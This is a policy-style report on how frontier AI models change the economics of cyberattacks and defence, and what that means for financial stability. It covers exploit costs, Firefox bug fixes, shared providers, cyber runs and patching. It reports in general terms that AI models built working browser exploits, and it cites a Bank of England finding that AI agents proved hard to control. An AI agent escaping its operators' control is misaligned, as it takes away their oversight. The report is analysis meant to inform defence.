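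Using a cheaper model saves money on tasks it can finish. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on short tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

By autumn, an open-weight model could reliably do a much harder task, building working attacks on Firefox. In experiments at Epoch AI, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3, which came out in August, built one for each of six successive releases, for about $1,000 of computing per release. An attacker could have stolen files from anyone who used one of these releases to visit a prepared web page. The $1,000 is the cost of a successful attack, so it doesn't need to be divided by a success rate.

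Preparation cost far more. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, or about $17,000 for each release it compromised. An attacker who kept using the method would spread that initial cost over more releases, and one exploit could work against many visitors. Similar spending on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack, although Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger model might change that.

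Defenders can also make attacks more expensive. Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates, so an attacker using this method might have to spend another $1,000 each week to keep up. The attacks on the most recent releases also depended on a second, unpublished vulnerability. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in late October, so future attackers will have to find another.

Newer models have also improved the attacker's odds. GPT-6.2 Astra finished AISI's harder range in all 12 completed attempts, at lower cost than GPT-6 Astra. Going from three successes in ten to ten in ten cuts the threshold by 70%. Success can't rise any further after that, so any further fall in the threshold has to come from lower costs.

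### Costs that tokens leave out

An attacker has other costs. AISI's 32-step attack began inside the network, so a real attacker would first have to break in or buy access. Someone then has to turn that access into money, for example by negotiating a ransom, selling the data or moving stolen funds through accounts that the police can't easily trace. Anyone who helps with this takes a share. Attackers also risk prison, although the risk may be small in a country that doesn't prosecute them.

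These costs can matter much more than the price of tokens. In a hypothetical attack, each attempt has a 30% chance of success and costs $1,000 in tokens and $20,000 in other expenses, mostly for people's time. If the attacker keeps half of the proceeds, a target must yield at least $140,000 to be worth attacking. A 90% cut in token prices lowers that threshold only to $134,000. If token prices stay the same but AI does enough of the human work to cut the other expenses to $5,000, the threshold falls to $40,000. The Mexican breach, in which one person did work that would normally need a team, is therefore more important economically than lower token prices.

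Aldasoro and colleagues note that criminals trade zero-days, stolen passwords and ready-made hacking tools on the black market, so someone who is good at breaking in can sell the access and leave the rest of the attack to others.

Cheaper tools make less difference to states than to criminals with small budgets or to individuals who attack for a cause or for notoriety. A state that wants to spy on a bank or disrupt a payment system isn't trying to make a profit, and could probably afford the attack at the old prices.

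### Why cheaper tools might favour attackers

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that AI could help attackers more than defenders, even if both adopt it at the same pace, because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

If a firm has 100 systems, each with a 1% chance of having a gap that an intruder could use, an attacker who can afford to examine only ten of them has about a 10% chance of finding a gap. If AI makes searching ten times cheaper, the same attacker can examine all 100, and the chance rises to 63%.

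The firm can use the same tools. If it finds and closes nine in ten gaps, the attacker's chance falls back to about 10%, even with all 100 systems to search. But the firm has to pay for both the search and the repairs, and keep searching as its systems change. Detecting and responding to an attack costs money even when the attack fails, and Aldasoro and colleagues add that defenders may need to spend more on computing to handle cheaper, more frequent attacks.

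Adrian and colleagues also think AI may help attackers more than defenders. Defensive AI works well only with good data, well-connected systems and competent management, and many firms lack these.

### What defenders can do that attackers can't

A software company can search its code for flaws before it sells the program. It usually has the source code, the version that programmers write and read, which is easier to check than the finished product. When it finds a flaw, one patch can protect every customer who installs it.

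Access to source code is no advantage for programs like Firefox, because anyone can read their code. The advantage may also be shrinking for programs whose code is private. Ament and colleagues note that AI is getting better at turning finished programs back into readable code, and that Anthropic has demonstrated this with Mythos on Windows. Patches can also help attackers. The GLM-5.3 attacks relied on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

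Defenders gain a stronger advantage by searching first, but it doesn't last. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Project Glasswing helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models. About five months after the project began, they judged that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which runs Glasswing and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI's experiments support their assessment of the model. The head start helped a bank only if someone had written the patches and the bank had installed them by then.

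Attackers also often need more than one flaw. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that a single serious flaw usually doesn't let an attacker take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection. Mozilla had changed the design of one layer after earlier reports from researchers. When its engineers read the records of the AI's searches, they saw that the change had stopped many attempts to get past that layer. Such a change can block attacks even when they depend on flaws nobody has found yet.

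### Firefox's 423 fixes

Firefox is the best-documented example of what AI can do for defenders. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Aldasoro and colleagues describe the sixfold jump from March to April. The April total was also at least fourteen times that of a typical month in 2025.

Mythos Preview found 271 of the April flaws in its first evaluation. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, and fixed them all in Firefox 150. The same model found about 37 more, which were fixed in other releases. Outside researchers reported 41, and other AI models and older methods found the remaining 74 or so.

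Part of the jump came from a system Mozilla had already built to run AI models on many parts of the code at once, test each suspected flaw and discard those it couldn't reproduce. Mozilla first used it with Claude Opus 4.6, which also found many previously unknown flaws. A software company without such a system might get much less out of the same model.

More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's repairs, and others sorted the reports and managed the releases. Flaws had become much easier to find, but people still had to fix each one carefully. Many of the programs that banks depend on have far fewer people working on them.

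### Whether the flaws will run out

In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argued that defenders could eventually win. Attackers have had an advantage because a skilled person can spend months looking for a single flaw that automated tools miss. If AI can find those flaws cheaply, defenders can use it to find and fix them. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and concluded that "the defects are finite".

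Even if that is true, the supply could last a long time. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that the 27 October release fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them rated high. Two weeks later, Firefox 160 fixed another 99, according to 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026). Together they fixed 266, fewer than in April but about ten times as many as in a typical month of 2025.

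Changes at Mozilla make this comparison less reliable. Since September it has released new versions more often. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla has also stopped grouping the memory flaws it finds itself under one CVE entry. In Firefox 150, three such entries covered 316 flaws. Comparing the number of entries in April and October would therefore show a surge that came partly from the new way of counting.

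New models also keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI had sent Mozilla the flaws along with suggested fixes. Firefox therefore still had undiscovered flaws after more than half a year of intensive searching, though it is hard to infer from these 81 how many are left.

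The overlap between two searches would be more informative, because it can be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. If one model finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the first model has found half of the second model's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the program has about 200. The two models have found 140 of them, so about 60 remain. If only ten flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be 800, with 630 still to find. The method tends to underestimate the total when both models are good at finding the same kinds of flaw. OpenAI's figure covers only previously unknown flaws, so it can't be used this way.

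Programmers also add flaws as they write new code, so the total will fall only if defenders remove flaws faster than programmers add them. Mozilla warns that AI-written software could become too complicated for people to understand, and that its flaws could then become harder to find at the same pace as the tools for finding them improve.

Other companies are also issuing many more fixes. 窓の杜 reports that in November, Microsoft's monthly updates fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities for the second month in a row. Only one of the November flaws was known to be in use by attackers. This is encouraging for Microsoft's customers, but they still have to install the updates, and attackers may target some of the other flaws now that they are public.

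### Passwords instead of flaws

Fixing every flaw in a bank's software would not stop someone who logs in with an employee's password. CrowdStrike found that most intrusions moved through authorised routes, which shows that intruders can do a lot without exploiting a software flaw. The finding doesn't measure how many intrusions involved stolen passwords.

AI can also make stealing passwords cheaper. Adrian and colleagues note that it can write convincing, personalised messages in large numbers to trick employees into giving up their login details. If better patching makes software flaws scarce and expensive, attackers will have more reason to buy or steal passwords. Mozilla's success with Firefox might then reduce attacks on banks by less than it reduces software flaws, because some attackers might switch to other methods.

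Aldasoro and colleagues use data from the American telecoms company Verizon to show that the share of breaches with a human element has fallen, but they caution that breach data are incomplete. Banks can limit the damage from a stolen password without having to find software flaws, by requiring a second proof of identity and giving each employee access only to the systems they need.

### Why firms search too little

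A bank that finds a flaw in widely used software helps every other user, but it alone pays for the search. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that firms may therefore spend too little on finding and reporting such flaws.

For example, 20 banks might use the same program, and a thorough search of it might cost $1 million. If the search saved each bank an average of $200,000 in losses from attacks, it would be worth $4 million to the group. But no bank would pay $1 million to save itself $200,000. Even if one bank stood to gain more than $1 million, it might wait, hoping another would pay first.

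The company that sells the program could do the search, but it may bear very little of the banks' losses, especially if its contracts limit its liability. If volunteers maintain the program, there may be no one responsible for paying for the search. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore recommend that authorities and firms coordinate their searches and share what they find. Adrian and colleagues see a case for government intervention, because the level of security that suits each firm may be too low for the financial system as a whole.

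Cheaper AI tools can reduce this problem. If the search cost $150,000 instead of $1 million, any of the 20 banks would have a reason to do it alone. People who compare attackers with defenders can overlook this economic benefit of AI, though it applies mainly to searching. Somebody still has to confirm the flaw, write the patch and persuade other users to install it, and most of the benefit of that work also goes to others.

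Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers who report flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues note that most of these programmes are reducing their payments because of frontier AI. Lower payments make sense if flaws are easier to find, but they make selling a flaw on the black market more attractive.

### The April fall in cybersecurity shares

Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues measured the fall in abnormal returns, which are the part of a share's movement not due to the wider market. They used data from December to March to estimate how each share normally moved with the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies. If a share usually rises 1.2% when the index rises 1%, but instead falls 5%, its abnormal return is −6.2%.

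They found the reaction notable because a more dangerous world should increase demand for security products. The common explanation was that investors expected AI to make many existing products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues also offer a more benign explanation, that firms might use the new models to defend themselves and so buy less from security companies. Security companies lose business either way, but under the second explanation their customers could be safer than before, so the fall in share prices doesn't show whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

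The BIS chart is also a small piece of evidence, because it covers only about two weeks and a limited group of companies. It starts on 6 April, so it leaves out any earlier reaction to the first leaks about the model. Investors can also be wrong about a new technology, particularly in its first week. Bank shares or the price of cyber insurance would show more directly whether they expected more damaging attacks on banks.

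## From one firm to the whole system: shared providers and market confidence

An attack on one bank is mainly that bank's problem, however fast or cheap it was. Bailey's letter connects it with the whole financial system through the few third-party providers that serve many firms. For that connection to work, four things have to be true:

1. Many financial firms rely on the same few providers.
2. One attack can disable many firms at once.
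3. The outage lasts longer than the firms' alternatives.
4. Customers and counterparties (the firms on the other side of a bank's trades and loans) then withdraw.

Researchers have documented the concentration of providers fairly well, but nobody has seen a cyberattack set off a run on a large bank. Chapter 3 of the IMF's April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, by Barbosa, Chen and colleagues, describes a similar path from one firm to the system through links between firms, a lack of substitutes for the service that fails, and a loss of confidence.

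### Many firms, few providers

Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, used data on about 5,000 financial firms and suppliers to build an index of how exposed American finance is to cyberattacks. The index is A × Σ(T × F), summed over all firms, where T is the weakness of a firm's cyber defences, F is the damage its failure would do to the rest of the system, and A is the strength of the threat from attackers. Because T is multiplied by F, a badly defended firm adds little to the index if nobody depends on it.

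For a technology supplier, F depends on how important its financial customers are. Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple are among the suppliers that contribute most. The top suppliers are roughly the companies with the most recorded vulnerabilities, though their counts are high partly because they sell so much software and so many people examine it.

The danger a supplier poses depends on what its customers use it for, not only on how many it has. A bank that uses Microsoft only for email can still make payments when the email fails, but a bank that keeps its accounts on a provider's machines may be unable to if those machines fail. Adrian and colleagues write that authorities have few standard measures of such dependence, so they may not know where the worst concentrations are. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to British financial stability, includes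 telecoms, energy and the frontier AI companies themselves in its view of the problem, according to the trade body UK Finance.

Sharing a provider can also make banks safer, because a specialist can spend more on security than a small bank can. Outages may then become rarer, but those that still happen affect every customer at once, as with shared software.

Kotidis and Schreft (2023) also describe an incentive problem in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*. Each bank is tempted to let the others check a shared provider. Changing providers is expensive, so a provider can neglect security without losing many customers.

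### A real attack on a shared provider

In 2023 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment, hit a cloud provider and caused outages at 60 American credit unions at once. The IMF gave this example in an April 2024 article, which Blueprint reprinted as *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability*. The incident shows that one attack can disable many firms, but most credit unions are small lenders, and the financial system can manage without 60 of them for a while.

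Kotidis and Schreft used confidential Federal Reserve data to study a more serious case, an attack lasting several days on a major provider to American banks. They do not disclose the provider's name or the dates of the attack. The provider took its own systems offline to limit the damage, and its customers lost their usual route to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments.

On the first day, these banks sent 46% less by value than banks that didn't use the provider. But the attack disrupted only 0.32% of all Fedwire payments, partly because the largest banks, which account for most of the money, usually connect to Fedwire directly. The affected banks could also send payments by slower, more manual methods. Without those methods, the attack would have disrupted 0.7% of payments.

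The trouble still reached banks with no connection to the provider. Those waiting for money from its customers ran short of cash for their own payments. Smaller banks tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve and larger ones from other banks, while the very largest used their own reserves, the money banks keep at the central bank. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, and banks that were short used the extra hours to catch up. This prevented the shortage from spreading to another group of banks.

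The outage lasted for days, but the banks' alternatives kept working throughout, and most banks were healthy and able to lend. The result might have been different if the provider had served the largest banks, which send so many payments that manual methods might not have kept up.

### Simulating an attack on the largest banks

In *Cyber Risk in the U.S. Financial System*, Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) estimated what could happen if an attacker reached those largest banks. They took the actual Fedwire payments for every day of 2018 and removed those sent by one of the five most active banks. The attacked bank kept absorbing money that other banks needed, because Fedwire credits a payment even if the recipient can't see it.

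They counted another bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day were more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. For example, a bank that usually held $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, would count as impaired below $8 billion. The 2021 revision of the paper gives these results:

| Simulated disruption | Result |
|---|---|
| One of the five banks sends nothing for a day | Banks with 38% of assets impaired on average, excluding the attacked bank |
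| The same outage lasts five days | Almost 60% impaired; the total shortfall grows from $122 billion to $1 trillion |
| A provider to several large and medium-sized banks fails for a day | Banks with 60% of assets impaired on average |
| One of the five banks fails and others hold back payments to protect themselves | Missing payments can exceed 2.5 times daily GDP |

The 38% is not quite comparable with the 60% for a failed provider, because the 60% appears to include the provider's own customers. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) lowered the 38% to 31% in the journal version of *Cyber risk and the US financial system*.

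A bank with $7.9 billion instead of its usual $10 billion counts as "impaired" because it is unusually short of cash, but it is far from failing and could borrow. The simulation also assumes that the attacked bank can't send any payments. In the real attack, the provider's customers still sent more than half of their normal payment value on the worst day. For a one-day outage, the simulation's result is therefore closer to an upper estimate of the first effects than to a prediction, though it could be too low if customers also began to withdraw their deposits.

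An attack can do more damage than an accident because the attacker can choose when it happens. Eisenbach and colleagues found that attacking on predictably busy days would increase the damage by about 11%. An attacker who somehow knew the whole network's payments in advance could increase it by about 63%.

The attacker might not need to break into a large bank either, because a small firm can matter to the system if a lot of money passes through it. On 23 of the 250 days, a well-chosen group of banks with less than $10 billion in assets could have impaired one of the top five by failing together. When the economists included American branches of foreign banks, the count rose to 180 days, and on most days two or fewer institutions were enough.

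An attack could also hit a financial market infrastructure, a shared system that handles payments, clearing, settlement or the recording of trades. Some of these systems reduce the cash banks need to send by netting, or cancelling out, what they owe each other. If one bank owes another $100 million and is owed $90 million, only $10 million has to move instead of $190 million. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if CHIPS, a large American netting system, went down, banks would have to send extra payments through Fedwire worth about three times their reserves.

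### Four disruptions and what held

Four recent disruptions show how far trouble spread in practice. Only the first was an attack.

In November 2023, ransomware hit the American broker-dealer of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), China's largest bank, and stopped it from clearing trades in US government bonds. Barbosa and colleagues report that this temporarily disrupted trading in one of the world's most important markets. More deliveries of bonds failed, but the bond market kept working. According to press reports at the time, the broker briefly owed another bank, BNY Mellon, about $9 billion. The parent company supplied money to cover the debt, and employees reportedly carried trade details across Manhattan on a USB stick.

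In August 2023, a technical fault stopped the Bank of England's settlement system for several hours, which delayed large payments through CHAPS across the country. The Bank repaired the system the same day and kept it open late so the waiting payments could go through. Banks had no real substitute for it, but the delay was so short that they didn't need one.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Banks, airlines and hospitals in many countries had trouble at the same time, which is very close to what Bailey fears from a shared provider. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but engineers had to repair many machines by hand. The main payment systems and stock exchanges kept running, although the London Stock Exchange's news service was interrupted.

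In February 2025, a hardware fault stopped the eurozone's main systems for settling large payments and securities trades, known as TARGET, for much of a day. Some people received wages, pensions or benefits late. The European Central Bank extended the operating day and worked through the backlog.

These cases support the claim that one failure can affect many firms. Depositors did not rush to withdraw their money in any of them, which is evidence that a single day's outage is not enough to cause a panic. They provide much less evidence about an outage lasting a week. The operators of CHAPS and TARGET also did not face an attacker, who might damage the backup as well or strike again during the repair.

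The best-known outage to outlast its victims' alternatives happened outside finance. In February 2024 a cyberattack forced Change Healthcare, which processes claims and payments for American doctors and hospitals, to stop its operations. Fliegelman and Stemp's *The Cyberattack on Change Healthcare* describes disrupted payments across the whole healthcare sector. Some services took weeks to return, and many medical practices ran short of cash. The parent company lent them billions of dollars to keep them going. The loans helped because the practices lacked cash and everyone knew roughly how much they were owed.

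### Why lending may not stop a cyber run

In an ordinary bank run, depositors fear that the bank will run out of money, so each tries to withdraw before the others. Even a sound bank can fail this way, because it has lent out most of its deposits and can't get that money back in a day. The central bank can stop such a run by lending the bank cash against its loans and bonds.

Emergency lending works only if the bank knows what it owes to whom. Suppose a bank owes its customers £10 billion and an attacker has scrambled the account balances. The central bank could lend it that amount, and the bank still wouldn't know whether to pay a particular customer £500 or £50,000. Eisenbach and colleagues note that emergency lending would not settle how to divide payments among a bank's customers, and suggest that the authorities might have to declare a bank holiday while the bank recovers its systems.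 How long the recovery takes depends on whether the bank has a clean copy of its records, which is why Bailey asks firms to prepare for bare-metal recovery.

If an attack stops a bank from paying anyone, the bank might not face a run at first, because depositors gain nothing by being early in the queue. But customers of other banks can still withdraw their money, and they may wonder whether their bank is next. *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) describes how an attack on Bank A could lead large depositors to leave Bank B, because they now think Bank B is more likely to be under attack too. Others may withdraw because they expect these depositors to leave. They may do this even if they are sure Bank B is solvent, because they fear losing access to money they need for the day's payments.

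Duffie and Younger studied 12 large American banks with $2.8 trillion in deposits from companies, funds and other institutions. The banks had enough cash and easily sold securities to cover 78% of these deposits. For an average large bank, they compared three scenarios in which institutions withdrew 24%, 50% or 75% of their money over 30 days. The 24% matches the assumptions behind existing liquidity rules, and the other two represent an adverse and a severe cyber run. They concluded that the banks could survive even a relatively extreme cyber run, and could also borrow from the Federal Reserve.

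Custody banks, which hold securities for investors, were below the average, with liquid assets covering only about 50% of these deposits. A 75% run would leave such a bank dependent on emergency loans.

Only reserves are available immediately, and they covered about 25% of the 12 banks' institutional deposits. If depositors withdrew 10% a day, close to the peak rate at some money market funds after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, reserves would last two and a half days. Then the banks would have to sell or pledge securities, which they could do only if their own systems worked. Runs have become faster since Duffie and Younger wrote. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day, though that run followed investment losses rather than a cyberattack.

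Duffie and Younger call their scenarios purely illustrative. The IMF article in Blueprint reports that there had been no significant cyber runs by April 2024, only modest and somewhat persistent withdrawals from smaller American banks after attacks.

Confidence can also fail without a successful break-in. Duffie and Younger cite a 2014 run on the Bulgarian bank FIB, which followed emails falsely suggesting that it was short of cash. Another Bulgarian bank was already in trouble, so the claim was easy to believe. AI makes convincing messages like these much easier to produce, and they can damage confidence without a shared provider or an outage.

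### No systemic cyber crisis so far

The main objection to Bailey's argument is that no cyberattack has yet caused a systemic crisis, despite an enormous number of attempts. Barbosa and colleagues found that almost one-fifth of the cyber incidents reported in the previous two decades affected financial firms, whose direct losses totaled nearly $12 billion. Across all industries, most reported losses were around $0.5 million. The IMF economists put an extreme loss at $2.5 billion or more. Direct losses on that scale could ruin a small bank, but hardly the financial system, in which JPMorgan Chase alone spends about $15 billion a year on technology.

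Twenty years without a systemic cyber crisis deserve some weight, but they can't rule out a rare event. If the chance of a crisis had been the same every year, that record would still be compatible with a chance of up to about 14% a year. Baker and Lee also point out that virtually every layer of the American financial system suffered a material attack in the five years before their study. Those attacks can be read as evidence that the system is resilient, because it survived them all, or that attackers can reach every part of it.

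Adrian and colleagues reply that AI makes simultaneous failures more likely, so past incidents are a poor guide to future ones. Backup arrangements usually assume that most other firms are still working. In the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied, banks that ran short could borrow from healthy ones. If several providers had failed in the same week, many of the lenders would have been victims too.

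When individual outages become more common, simultaneous outages can increase much faster. Suppose ten important providers each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in any week, independently of the others. Two or more would fail in the same week about once every four and a half years. If AI doubled each provider's chance to 2%, this would happen about once every 14 months, almost four times as often. Simultaneous outages would be even more frequent if the providers shared a vulnerability that one attacker could use against all of them.

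These numbers are invented, and neither Adrian and colleagues nor Bailey estimates how much AI has raised the real chance. Defenders can also use AI to find shared vulnerabilities first, which would lower the chance. The South Korean attacks of October 2026 are the best evidence that AI tools can help attackers reach many financial firms within weeks, but those attackers stole personal data and did not stop the banks from operating. The reply is a good reason to distrust the calm record, but it doesn't show that a crisis is likely.

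### How leverage could make a shock worse

The damage from an attack also depends on the state of the markets at the time. The Federal Reserve (2022) distinguishes sudden shocks, such as cyberattacks, from weaknesses, such as leverage, that build up gradually and cause problems in times of stress.

Leverage makes price falls worse by forcing investors to sell. Suppose a fund has $20 million of its own and borrows $80 million to buy $100 million of shares, so its holdings are five times its own money. If prices fall by 5%, the shares are worth $95 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $15 million. To get back to five times, it can hold only $75 million, so it has to sell $20 million of shares into a falling market. A fund that had borrowed only half of its $100 million would have to sell $5 million to get back to its original ratio, and a fund without debt wouldn't have to sell anything.

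These sales push prices down further and may force other funds to sell. According to Regulation Tomorrow, Bailey also mentions momentum strategies, in which investors buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, adding to the pressure. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described a "substantial increase" in leverage in equity markets since December 2025.

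A cyberattack could start such a fall by frightening investors or by forcing sales. When prices drop, lenders often demand more cash from leveraged funds the same day. If an outage stops a fund from paying, the lender may sell the fund's shares even though the fund has the money. In a simulation by Eisenbach and colleagues, banks with less stable funding were more likely to be impaired, so the firms hit by missing payments may also be those whose lenders withdraw funding first.

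High AI valuations are another way an attack on one firm could affect the wider financial system. If investors pay 40 times a company's annual profit because they expect fast growth, then decide that 30 times is enough, the share price falls by 25% without any change in profit. A serious attack might change investors' minds in this way if it used a frontier model or brought down a large cloud company. Microsoft and Google are important suppliers to banks and leading investors in AI, so an attack through one of them could disrupt banks' systems and reduce the value of bank customers' investments at the same time.

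The losses would reach bondholders as well as shareholders. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that AI-related bond issues by hyperscalers will exceed $305 billion in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

A recent fall in French government bonds, unrelated to any cyberattack, is a useful test of the leverage argument. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that hedge funds reducing their borrowing helped push French yields up and bond prices down. Leverage made the fall worse, but the effects on other markets, including British government bonds, were limited.

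### The Bank of England's November assessment

The Bank published that report on 26 November, three months after Bailey's letter. The Financial Policy Committee wrote that frontier AI had continued to improve since July, particularly AI agents and open-weight models, and that recent incidents had shown how hard agents are to control. It judged that these developments were making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability" and tying firms more closely together through common technologies and providers.

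This is firmer than the letter, in which Bailey wrote only that frontier AI "may have the ability" to change cyber risk, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Bailey chairs the committee. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of the financial firms that responded expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That figure doesn't separate moderate from high, and it covers each firm's own risks rather than the danger to the whole system.

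The committee found in its summary that the British financial system had been resilient. It also warned of a greater risk that several weaknesses would cause trouble at once, which it attributed to higher interest rates and government debt, and to the way companies finance AI investment. It discussed cyber risk separately, without predicting a cyber crisis or saying that an attack would set off the other weaknesses. The Bank is still testing that possibility. In October an industry group simulated the loss of a global cloud provider, and the authorities planned a December rehearsal of their response to several simultaneous frontier AI incidents.

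## What the letter asks of financial firms

As FSB chair, Bailey cannot give banks orders, so his requests matter only if firms act on them or national supervisors demand something similar. He gives firms no deadline or measurable target.

The chair asks for faster patching, the ability to rebuild systems from bare metal, preparation for several firms failing at once, and more resilient providers. Banks already do some of each. Most of the difficulty is doing this much faster without causing the disruption they are trying to prevent.

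### How a patch gets into a bank

When a software company discloses a vulnerability, a bank's staff first check whether the bank uses the program, and on which machines. They then work out whether an attacker could reach the flaw on those machines, and rank it against the other flaws waiting to be fixed. Engineers test the patch on spare machines. Someone with authority over changes approves a time to install it, often at night or over a weekend. Staff install it on a few machines, then on the rest, and check that the flaw is gone.

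A delay at any of these steps holds up the whole process, and so far AI has mainly sped up the search for flaws. Two days after the FSB published Bailey's letter, the British regulator, the FCA, published *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a review of how firms were coping. Firms said that AI was helping to find vulnerabilities faster than they could respond. Experts discarded many of the models' findings, but enough were genuine to strain the people who make repairs. The FCA told firms to look for bottlenecks in checking findings, testing patches and approving emergency changes. It did not publish patching times, so the review doesn't show how long the delays are.

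A bank team that can install 50 patches a week keeps up if 45 arrive, but if 60 arrive, its backlog grows by ten a week. After a year, 520 patches are waiting, and a new one will wait more than ten weeks. Finding flaws faster makes this worse unless the bank also hires engineers, automates some of the work or gets better at deciding what can wait.

Banks have usually ranked vulnerabilities by severity score, which can mislead. A flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 on an isolated test machine may be harmless, while two flaws rated 5, one on a public website and one on the server behind it, may together give an attacker access to customer records. Firms told the FCA that frontier models can find such combinations, and several now rank flaws more by the disruption an attack could cause than by individual scores. This method is better, but it needs an accurate map of which systems depend on which, and the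 FCA found that AI was also exposing weaknesses in firms' maps. Because moderate flaws can be combined, banks can no longer safely ignore them. Crisanto and colleagues report that the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, has asked those banks to look for even minor flaws.

### Speed against safety

An example with invented figures illustrates the FSB Plenary's June warning about hurried patching. Suppose an untested patch has an 8% chance of stopping a bank's payments, and each day of testing halves that chance but gives attackers another day to strike. The table adds the two risks together for slow attackers, who have a 0.5% chance of success per day, and for fast ones, who have a 2% chance. It counts an outage and an attack as equally harmful.

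| Days of testing | Risk from the patch | Total risk, slow attackers | Total risk, fast attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 4% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 8.5% |

The bank should test a patch for three or four days if attackers are slow but only one or two if they are fast, even though the shorter test makes a faulty patch about four times as likely to get through. A bank that responds sensibly to faster attackers will therefore cause more of its own outages. Better testing helps with both problems. If automation let engineers do two days' testing in one, the lowest total risk against fast attackers would fall from 6% to 4%.

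A faulty update to shared software can hit every user at once, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024, so the danger is greater for the system than for one bank. Installing a patch on a few machines first limits the damage. Each bank would also prefer to let others install a patch first and find any faults, but if they all wait, none is protected from the flaw the patch fixes.

If a bank can't patch a system quickly, it can cut the system off from the internet, switch off the faulty feature or watch the system more closely until the patch is ready. The technology companies' open letter of 27 August recommended such substitutes for systems that firms cannot patch without disrupting essential services, according to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*. Banks can also close a service for an hour on an ordinary weekday. The Institute of International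 Finance, a trade body for banks, argues that customers and supervisors should treat such planned downtime as responsible practice and not as a failure.

According to British industry guidance from June, the time for fixing vulnerabilities is expected to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours. Before that, organisations had been falling behind. Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that they fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on an American government critical list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Verizon's data cover many industries, and banks may do better. Slow repairs matter because exploited vulnerabilities were the way in for 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, compared with 13% for stolen login details.

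### Rebuilding on empty machines

A bank needs bare-metal recovery when it can't trust its computers because an intruder may have altered anything on them. It has to start with empty machines and restore the operating systems, the programs and then the data. An ordinary backup helps when the bank has lost files but can still trust its computers.

Even after engineers wipe a machine's disk, it may be unsafe, because malicious code can survive in the firmware, the built-in software that starts the computer. The bank has to rewrite the firmware or find machines that the intruder never reached. Keeping a second set of equipment switched off is expensive, but a bank that orders hundreds of servers after an attack may wait weeks for them, and longer if other victims are ordering too.

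Engineers then install system images, which are saved copies of an operating system with its programs and settings. An image has to date from before the break-in, so it will lack recent patches, perhaps including the one for the flaw that let the intruder in. Engineers have to add those patches before they connect the machine to anything. They also have to restart systems in the right order, since a payment program may not run until the system that checks users' identities is working. According to an article in ABA Banking Journal, many banks discover only during the recovery that restoring a database does not restore the network routes and digital certificates that let systems communicate. The article adds that at many community banks, only one engineer knows the recovery plan.

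The data come from backups, which attackers often try to destroy first. CSBS, the association of American state bank supervisors, recommends a full backup at least once a day and two copies on different kinds of storage. Ideally, the bank should keep at least one copy offline or in a form that nobody can alter. Copying 500 terabytes back over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second would take more than four and a half days.

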